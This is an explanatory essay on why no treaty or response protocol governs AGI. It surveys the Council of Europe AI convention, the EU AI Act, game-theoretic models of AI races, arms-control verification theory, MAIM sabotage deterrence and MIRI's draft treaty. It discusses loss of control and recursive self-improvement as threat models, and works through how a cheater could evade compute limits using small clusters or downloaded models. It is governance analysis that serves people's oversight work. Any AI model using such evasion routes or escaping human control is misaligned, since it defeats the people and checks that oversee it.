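# Why no treaty or response protocol governs artificial general intelligence, and whether open letters have slowed its development

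## Terms, and the law that exists in December 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, are trying to build one. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how they train or release frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Governments have also not agreed on an international procedure for responding to a system that escapes human control, including who would warn whom and who could order a shutdown. Since 2015, researchers have tried to change this with open letters, which are public appeals with named signatories. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed one in July 2026.

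Some binding law on AI exists. The United States has signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI, and the European Union can fine the largest developers billions of euros under its own statute. Neither the treaty nor the statute limits how capable a system may become.

### Four terms, and why drafters struggle with them

Definitions of AGI differ in which tasks they count. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper on whether AI agents could obey international agreements, uses a related concept, the "full AI agent", which can do whatever a person can do at a computer. That standard excludes plumbing, which a standard based on economically valuable work might include. A company could honestly report that it had built AGI under one definition and was years away under another.

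Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than people in nearly all intellectual work. Since September 2026 the White House has also used "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general, so an American offer of talks on super intelligence may refer to AI of any kind. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, contain or shut down an AI system.

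A treaty on AGI would need a more precise definition of the term than an essay does, because the wording would determine who had broken the treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms. The scholarly commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* applies this rule to the European treaty. "AGI" has no settled ordinary meaning. If a treaty banned training an AGI without permission, a developer could point to the tasks its system still fails and deny that the ban applied, while a rival government could point to everything the system does well. Both could be arguing in good faith. The dispute would also come too late, because nobody can test a system's abilities until some version of it exists, and by then someone may have copied it.

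Drafters therefore rely on things they can measure, most often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its strictest class once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The main advantage of this measure is that a company can estimate it before training starts. But compute only loosely tracks ability, since better methods get more out of the same hardware. Recursive self-improvement makes this worse, because if AI systems find the better methods themselves, a model could become much more dangerous while staying under the threshold. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states might agree to limit "uncontrollably rapid automated AI research", but they would have to define "uncontrollably".

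The definition of loss of control is hard to apply because "reliably" is a matter of degree. A strict definition would delay the duty to warn other governments until a warning was no longer much use, while a loose one would require a warning every time a software agent ignored a stop command for a minute.

### What each kind of instrument can compel

Governments and companies can commit themselves in several ways that differ greatly in how binding they are, but news reports often call all of them "agreements".

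| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it can compel | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | States that ratify it | Specific acts and limits, with inspections or a court if the parties write them in | None for frontier AI |
| Framework convention (a treaty of general duties) | States that ratify it | Broad duties that each state carries out in its own way; later protocols can add detail | Council of Europe convention |
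| Political declaration | Nobody, in law | Nothing; a government that ignores it risks only its reputation | Bletchley Declaration of 2023 |
| Company commitment | The company, for as long as it chooses | Little, unless a law or contract gives it effect | Safety policies that AI developers publish |
| Domestic law | Companies and people within reach of the state | Disclosure, testing, fines, withdrawal from sale | EU AI Act (strictly, the law of a union of states) |

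The rows are ordered by diplomatic weight, which is a poor guide to what would stop a company. A treaty creates duties for states and affects a developer only when the developer's own government passes or applies a domestic law. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore need two steps to work, and either could fail. *Treaty-Following AI* calls the missing top row "advanced AI agreements", which it defines as AI-specific treaties that states may "soon or eventually" conclude to regulate the development, capabilities or use of advanced AI agents.

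Some instruments fall between two rows. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of guidelines that companies may sign. Chatham House, the London policy institute, calls it highly contested, non-binding and therefore vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents the code as how most of the relevant developers are meeting their binding duties. Both descriptions are fair, because a company can refuse the code but must then satisfy the regulator in some other way.

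### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Parties must ensure that activities across the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide for transparency, accountability, privacy and equal treatment, give people a way to complain when an AI system has seriously affected their rights, and seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

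The drafters had everyday decisions in mind. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) gives examples such as welfare payments, credit checks, hiring, asylum procedures and policing. It states that the convention does not set out to regulate AI technologies "as such" or to create new human rights. The convention defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This covers both spam filters and the most powerful models, and no clause separates them by capability, although states must fit their measures to the severity and probability of harm.

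The convention also has exemptions. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided the state still respects international law. National defense is outside the convention's scope. So is research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption may matter most for AGI, because the training of a frontier model, and much of any recursive self-improvement, would take place inside a laboratory before release.

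Private companies, which build nearly all frontier systems outside China, get lighter treatment than public authorities. Each state must address the risks companies create but may choose how, and the explanatory report allows "administrative and voluntary measures". The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show different choices. Norway will apply the convention's main chapters to companies, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

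Article 16 obliges each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI. Each party makes that assessment alone, by its own view of what is compatible with human rights, and because the clause concerns uses, it does not obviously cover training runs. Under another clause, parties are to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI risks, including those found in research. This is the closest the treaty comes to a duty to warn, but it sets no deadline and designates no line of communication. The treaty has no international inspectors. Parties report to a conference of the parties within two years and then periodically, settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and can leave on roughly three months' notice.

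The convention is also not yet in force. Twenty states and the EU have signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but signatories accept its duties only when they ratify it. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the treaty office's monthly log, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (Council of Europe, 2026). The November log shows no other action on the convention, but it ran only to the 9th when it was copied late that month. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least two of the three ratifications still needed must come from members. The convention takes effect at least three months after those conditions are met, so even if all three ratifications arrived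 before the end of December, it would bind nobody until 1 April 2027.

The convention is a framework, and its preamble invites "further instruments" on specific issues, but membership and the defense exemption are obstacles to adding a protocol on frontier AI. China took no part in the negotiations and cannot sign. Once the convention is in force, China could join only by invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The drafters took the wording of the defense exemption from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts national defense outside the organization's remit, so a protocol negotiated in Strasbourg could hardly reach military AI without a change to that statute.

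### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, comes much closer to the subject. It has a special class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Commission describes as the most advanced models. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one. They must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Most of them have signed the code of practice, which requires them to examine risks such as loss of control and help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

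These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €1.5 billion for a company with sales of €50 billion. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers only if those fail. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

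The Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou must comply if it offers its model to Europeans. The AI Office can take a model off the European market but cannot halt a training run in Texas. The Act does not cover most research and development before a model's release, though the duty to notify is a partial exception. If a company used a powerful system only in-house, outside Europe, to design its successor, the AI Office would have no model on the European market to recall.

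Military and intelligence work is mostly exempt as well. According to a proposal text published by EU Monitor, the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them, and national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. This exclusion is narrower than the convention's, because the word "exclusively" means the Act still covers a commercial model that an intelligence agency also uses. Still, a government project to build AGI for its own security services could fall outside both the Act and the convention.

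Even where the Act applies in full, it sets no level of capability at which development must stop. It imposes a duty to assess and mitigate risks, and bans only particular practices and outputs. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. That ban came in the AI Omnibus, a July 2026 package of amendments that also delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate class, until December 2027 and August 2028.

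Chatham House finds that the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become a world standard because companies find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere, "has yet to materialize" in AI. It says many governments that might have copied the Act have turned to softer rules or to bilateral deals with Washington or Beijing, and that only €1 billion has been set aside to enforce and implement the Act. The Act does constrain how companies sell frontier models in Europe, and is probably the strongest constraint any of them faces from a law written with such models in mind, but it does not bind the American and Chinese governments.

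### Three questions to keep apart

Chatham House attributes the lack of a treaty mainly to rivalry. It says the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by international agreement, and that China cannot accept checks that would open its models and training processes to outsiders. If rivalry is the main obstacle, better treaty drafting will not help much, but if the obstacle is that nobody can verify a limit cheaply and discreetly, engineers could remove some of it.

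A response protocol is a procedure, agreed in advance, for who detects, reports, decides and acts when a dangerous AI event occurs. Unlike a treaty of limits, it would not require states to slow their race to develop AI. Chatham House thinks durable governance of AI may emerge only from a crisis. If so, the protocol has to come first, because governments would need it during the crisis that might produce the treaty.

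Whether open letters slow development is a separate question, because a letter could make a company delay a release without leading to any law, or help pass a law that does not change the speed of research. The letters also differ in their aims. A pause is a temporary halt to training systems above a stated level of capability or compute. Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of frontier development across companies and countries, with or without a pause. Crediting a letter with either requires measuring the pace before and after it, and having some idea of what the companies would have done if nobody had signed.

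## Theory of why rivals rarely agree to limit a technology

Rivals do sometimes sign treaties, so rivalry alone cannot explain why there is no treaty on frontier AI. In 1987, while still Cold War adversaries, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a more exact account of when rivals can and can't hold back together.

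### Two states and a catastrophe

Suppose two states each decide whether to limit a technology or race to develop it. If both limit it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both spend heavily and neither ends up ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters.

Suppose two states each choose whether to race to develop a technology or limit it. If the other state limits, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by limiting. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by limiting. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to limit does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise even if the other keeps it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025)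 attribute this view to people who want their own country to race, but dispute it.

The model can also include a catastrophe in which both states lose an amount L. The catastrophe happens with probability p if one state races and with probability q if both do.

| Payoff to a state that chooses to | if the other limits | if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| limit | 3 | 0 − pL |
| race | 4 − pL | 1 − qL |

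Limiting is now the best reply to a limiting rival when 3 > 4 − pL, or pL > 1. It is the best reply to a racing rival only when (q − p)L > 1. The second condition depends on q − p because a state whose rival is already racing can avoid adding to the danger but cannot remove the part its rival creates.

If p is 10% and q is 15%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 10. When L is above 20, each state should limit even if the other races. Between 10 and 20, they are in a coordination game, where each wants to limit if the other will and to race if the other won't. An agreement in that range needs no punishment to enforce it if both sides believe in it, but doubt about the other side can destroy it. When L is 15, a state should limit if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. When L is 11, it needs to be about 82% sure. Greater fear of the technology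 can therefore make up for some lack of trust.

Greater fear of a catastrophe does not always lead states to limit the technology, though. If one reckless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, q equals p, and limiting is never the best reply to a racing rival, however large L is. If the second racer adds most of the danger, as when p is 5%, q is 20% and L is 10, each state wants to be the only one racing, so each has a reason to commit to racing early to make the other give way. Governments can also hold different beliefs. With p and q back at 10% and 15%, a government that puts L at 30 will limit, while one that puts it at 5 will race.

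### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, replaces the yes-or-no choice with a choice of how much safety to give up. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e stands for enmity: at 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution sought is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own.

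With µ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra competitors raise the risk of an AI going wrong by giving each team more reason to cut safety. When nobody knows anyone's capability, cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cut also makes the team's own AI more likely to go wrong, but that matters only if the team wins, and with five teams it wins only a fifth of the time. So each team cuts more. However, extra teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting safety. In that case only weak teams cut it, and the winner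 of a large field is seldom weak.

Surprisingly, teams can become less safe once they can see each other's capabilities. The leader then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team, but if its lead is narrow, it gives up most of its safety to do so. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams cuts the risk from 42% to about 23%.

The teams in this model choose once and never see what the others do, so they cannot keep a bargain or punish a breach. Later models show that this assumption matters a lot for the finding about knowledge.

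*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of two states that has the same pair of thresholds as the payoff example. Each state can pause, which makes its system safe, or race, which improves its odds of reaching superintelligence first but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the model's formulas make pausing the best reply to a pausing rival once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing becomes the best reply to a racing rival only when a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. If winning brings 70% of the full advantage, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

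The leader and the laggard can also have different incentives. If one state's lead is large enough that it would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, it will pause even against a racing laggard once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.4 times the value of a safe win. The laggard has little to lose, so it keeps racing against a pausing leader until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value. Between these two thresholds, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

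Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' fear of catastrophe is rising, citing expert letters, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration. This half of the paper is weaker, because those sources show that scientists and voters are worried and that governments will sign a statement saying so, but not what a head of government would give up. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a moratorium.) "Pausing" in the model is also milder than a real moratorium. In the model, somebody still builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize, whereas a real moratorium would postpone the benefits for everyone.

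*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion. In this 2025 model, players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is", because coming second is worth so little that waiting has almost no value. The payoff example shows part of this result when q equals p, because L then no longer affects the reply to a racing rival. The two papers disagree mostly about what a state can still hope for if it holds back and loses.

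### What firms can see of each other

In two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, the players can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a constant rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's. The firms can pace, meaning advance exactly as fast as safety does.

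The result again has two thresholds. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because the extra growth from racing is worth more than the risk. Above (1 − g)α, racing at every point is no longer an equilibrium. Between the thresholds, the firms can settle into either permanent pacing or constant racing. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the hazard is 0.9, which lies between the thresholds of 0.5 and 1. Two tied firms earn 0.40 on the paper's scale if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. But if its rival is set on racing, a firm with a small lead earns slightly less by slowing down than by racing, so it races too. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because it reduces what a firm gains by racing.

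Fudenberg and Koh then consider firms that can hide their progress. AI companies usually have internal models more capable than the ones they sell, and rivals see the internal models only on release. A firm that secretly races during that delay builds a lead its rival cannot undo by racing in response. In the middle range, when the hazard also has a low enough ceiling, pacing lasts only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay.

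Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart. In their model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competing firms advance the technology only to a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because it reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

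Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge about rivals raises the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it lowers it. The results are compatible because the first concerns knowing that a rival is close behind, which is a reason to hurry, and the second concerns knowing that a rival has kept its promise, which is a reason to keep one's own. However, an inspector who checks the promise will often also learn how close the rival is.

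### Why states refuse inspectors

States have usually refused inspections, even though inspection seems the obvious way to assure a rival that they are keeping an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the puzzle that states rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races waste money and some deal should nearly always leave both sides better off. Fear of secret cheating does not explain why such deals are rare, because a state could let the other side inspect its territory.

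According to this theory, rivals rarely agree to limit a technology because inspections reveal too much. For a deal to work, monitoring must have a high enough chance of catching cheating to deter it. It must also not reveal so much about the monitored state's weaknesses that the other side prefers to attack, or to arm against what it has learned. The first requirement sets a minimum level of access and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, there is no deal unless spies and satellites can detect cheating from outside.

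Their model implies that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain nothing it could not have gained by arming openly without a deal, and the deal would save both sides the cost of arming.

Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that hid the weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have made it easier to kill him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

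Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, since battleships take years to build and spies could count them. They did not limit aircraft. A factory for civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers, and Britain refused the inspections that might have caught this, partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had.

Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Although these cases are large, the figure does not mean that this trade-off was the deciding obstacle in 40% of failures to reach agreement. Historians who stress domestic politics would explain some of the same cases differently.

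They do not discuss AI, but their two requirements readily apply to it. A data centre resembles a battleship in being huge, expensive and hot enough for a satellite to find. But its use is as hard to determine from outside as the aircraft factory's, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and a photograph of the roof will not show which. Inspectors would have to examine the computing itself, which contains the secrets.

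The most sensitive secret is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what the system does. An inspector who copies the weights has the model, or most of what is needed to run it, whereas an inspector who sees a missile doesn't gain a missile. Training methods are even easier to take, because a person can remember them. A plan of the building's power and cooling would help anyone who wanted to disable it. So the maximum safe level of access may be low, at least for inspectors sent by a rival government.

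Some limits would be easier to check than others. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing nuclear material, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into bombs, which a state could do at any of its many military bases. A cap on very large training runs resembles the ban on production. A ban on possessing certain weights, or on modifying an existing model, resembles the ban on building bombs, because the files fit on a few drives that could be anywhere. The cap would still become less effective over time, as any compute threshold does.

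A neutral body can ease the trade-off by inspecting a state and reporting only whether it is complying, but both sides must trust the body not to leak, which Iraq had good reason to doubt. Another way is to use sensors that reveal only one fact. For the 1987 missile treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Several groups are working on the technical question of whether engineers can do the same for chips.

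### How AI changes the game

Private companies build most frontier AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, while a government has to consider its population. The same technology can therefore leave firms in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in a coordination game. In that case, a domestic law that binds every firm is worth having even before any treaty. Private ownership should also affect how easy inspection is, though the direction is unclear. Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites to be easier to open because they hold few military secrets, but a government may regard the secrets of a civilian AI laboratory as vital to defense.

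Civilian and military uses of AI also overlap more than those of aircraft did. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma: states want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman mention an extreme solution in a footnote: the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made any breach easy to spot. Nobody was willing to give up civilian vehicles. A ban on all large data centres would be similarly easy to check, but getting states to agree to it would be similarly hard because trillions of dollars have been committed to building the centres.

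Nobody can be sure who is ahead. Released models give some idea, but internal ones may be much more advanced, and a government cannot tell from outside how much a rival laboratory's unpublished methods are worth. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that doubt about relative position makes a moratorium easier to sustain, in line with the older finding that ignorance is safer. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that doubt about what a rival is doing in secret makes one harder to sustain. An agreement would have to reduce doubt about secret work without removing too much of the doubt about who is ahead, and it isn't obvious how.

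A small lead could also become permanent, because the first laboratory to achieve recursive self-improvement might keep extending its lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In the payoff example, this raises the payoff for racing alone and lowers the payoff for limiting alone. Suppose they become 10 and −5 instead of 4 and 0. With the same probabilities as before, limiting is the best reply to a limiting rival only if the loss from the catastrophe exceeds 70, instead of 10. It is the best reply to a racing rival only if the loss exceeds 120, instead of 20.

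But recursive self-improvement is also a likely way to lose control of a system, so p and q would rise too, and the thresholds for L would fall again. Whether faster AI research makes agreement harder or easier depends on which effect is larger, and no one has measured either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing advocates overestimate the prize and forget that when one country races, it encourages the other to race.

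### Threatened sabotage instead of a treaty

If a state can neither inspect a rival's project nor trust the rival's promises, it might still hold the rival back by threatening to wreck the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

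The argument is roughly that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons quickly enough to dominate everyone else, perhaps even to defeat nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on assurances that it would behave well, so they would try to stop the project first, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing. They could probably succeed, since data centres are hard to hide or bury, chip supply chains are fragile, and laboratories have weak security. If each side knows this, neither has much to gain from trying to dominate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the threat needs supporting measures: responses that start small and escalate, talks about where the limits lie, and restraint in fortifying data centres. It compares the idea more to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program than to nuclear retaliation.

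*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr for the research institute RAND, raises what may be the most damaging objection. A state loses its program whether it is sabotaged or gives the program up voluntarily. In the payoff example, suppose a lone racer succeeds half the time and gets 4, and is sabotaged the other half and gets 3, the same as if it had limited the technology. It averages 3.5, which is more than 3, so it races. To deter it, sabotage would have to leave it with less than 2, which means inflicting damage beyond the loss of the project.

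Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to talk would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would keep racing regardless of the consequences once it saw how far others would escalate. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a way to slow a rival, but it is less convincing as a case for MAIM as a substitute for a treaty, because the extra damage that makes the threat work could also start a war.

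Other critics worry about mistakes. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold warns that sudden advances could catch governments unprepared. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium and so invites miscalculation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers belong to any race for superintelligence and that clear signals would reduce them. They are right that the danger exists without MAIM, but a public doctrine of sabotage would reduce it only if rivals took the signals as restraint rather than as preparation for an attack.

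Timing is also in dispute. David Abecassis argues that self-improvement could run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years, and that states could set an earlier limit if the process would be faster. In response to the complaint that the limits are vague, they point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a power outage is obvious to everyone, while outsiders may not see a laboratory begin automated research.

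MAIM does not escape the inspection problem, because a state has to know what is running in its rival's data centres before it can threaten the right project. Coe and Vaynman's theory also suggests that states will resist inspection under MAIM, since it requires them to leave their most valuable computers exposed to attack, and that kind of exposure made Iraq and Britain refuse inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual threats will push states toward verification, which will gradually replace the threats. That may happen, and a treaty with no court behind it may need some threat to enforce it. But at the start, a government that expects sabotage has more reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres.

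### Which game the states are in

In these models, whether rivals agree to limit a technology depends on how much danger the second racer adds, how bad it is to come second, and how long cheating can stay hidden. Treaty drafters who find a way to expose secret projects sooner could make possible a deal that goodwill alone would not sustain.

The models cannot supply the values of their own inputs. The 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' model comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, and nobody can look up how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a geopolitical victory. Most of the models also treat a state as one person with fixed aims. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* instead argues that a change of leader or a period of unrest can open the way to arms control between adversaries who had refused it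 before.

States race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may also race in a coordination game if neither trusts the other, so the race itself doesn't show which game they are in. What the players say is poor evidence too. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both said they would favor slowing down if all their competitors did. Someone in a coordination game would say this, but so would someone in a prisoner's dilemma who hopes the others will slow down first. An offer that requires some sacrifice, such as letting outsiders examine an unreleased model, would be better evidence, because a company or state that meant to cheat would have more to lose by it.

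## Technical studies of whether limits could be checked

How quickly outsiders could expose a secret AI project depends on what a treaty forbids, because a giant training run leaves far larger traces than a new idea does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft treaty, tries to restrict both in fifteen articles with commentary. A conference version by Scher and colleagues appeared in July 2026. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

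### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Article I of the draft bars member states from developing superintelligence or letting anyone on their territory do so. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft presumes that any unauthorized development above its numerical limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

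| Limit | Level | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ operations in a training run | A ban |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | A ban |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² operations | Advance reporting of code and data, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Covered chip cluster | Computing capacity or memory of more than 16 H100-equivalents | A duty to keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

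The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Companies already train models above these limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and MIRI's *Summary* reports that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ as of 2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train successors on that scale. MIRI's ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold, above which developers only have extra duties.

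An Executive Council would govern by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body under it would run the monitoring and update the limits. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every covered cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and hand over a register of the chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

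The draft would also require states to monitor or ban research on stronger general-purpose training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

A state that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the council approved, the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But approval would require consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious gap because the treaty is mainly meant to reassure those two countries about each other, although each could still monitor the other with its own spies and satellites.

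Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. If sanctions and other pressure failed to stop a dangerous project, a member could use cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes against it, whether or not the state responsible had joined. The member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A state could leave on a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its covered chips first.

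### How a compute limit buys time

The size of a training run follows from a multiplication:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored has 16 chips. If each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of it in practice, the cluster does 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and needs about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues get two years for the same cluster because they assume 50% of top speed and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. On either estimate, someone cheating with one small cluster would need years and would risk discovery throughout.

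The protection is weaker for models that already exist. The same 16 chips would pass the post-training limit of 10²³ in about six months, so a group that had downloaded a powerful model could break the treaty without owning enough chips to have to declare them. A hundred such clusters working together would reach 10²⁴ in 18 days, so the draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster.

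Efficiency gains weaken the limits over time. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, two years after the treaty took effect, 1.1 × 10²³ operations would achieve what required 10²⁴ at the start, and the 16 chips could perform them in under seven months instead of five years. A year later they would need about ten weeks. To preserve the five-year delay, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to about two after two years and to less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of gains at the estimated rate.

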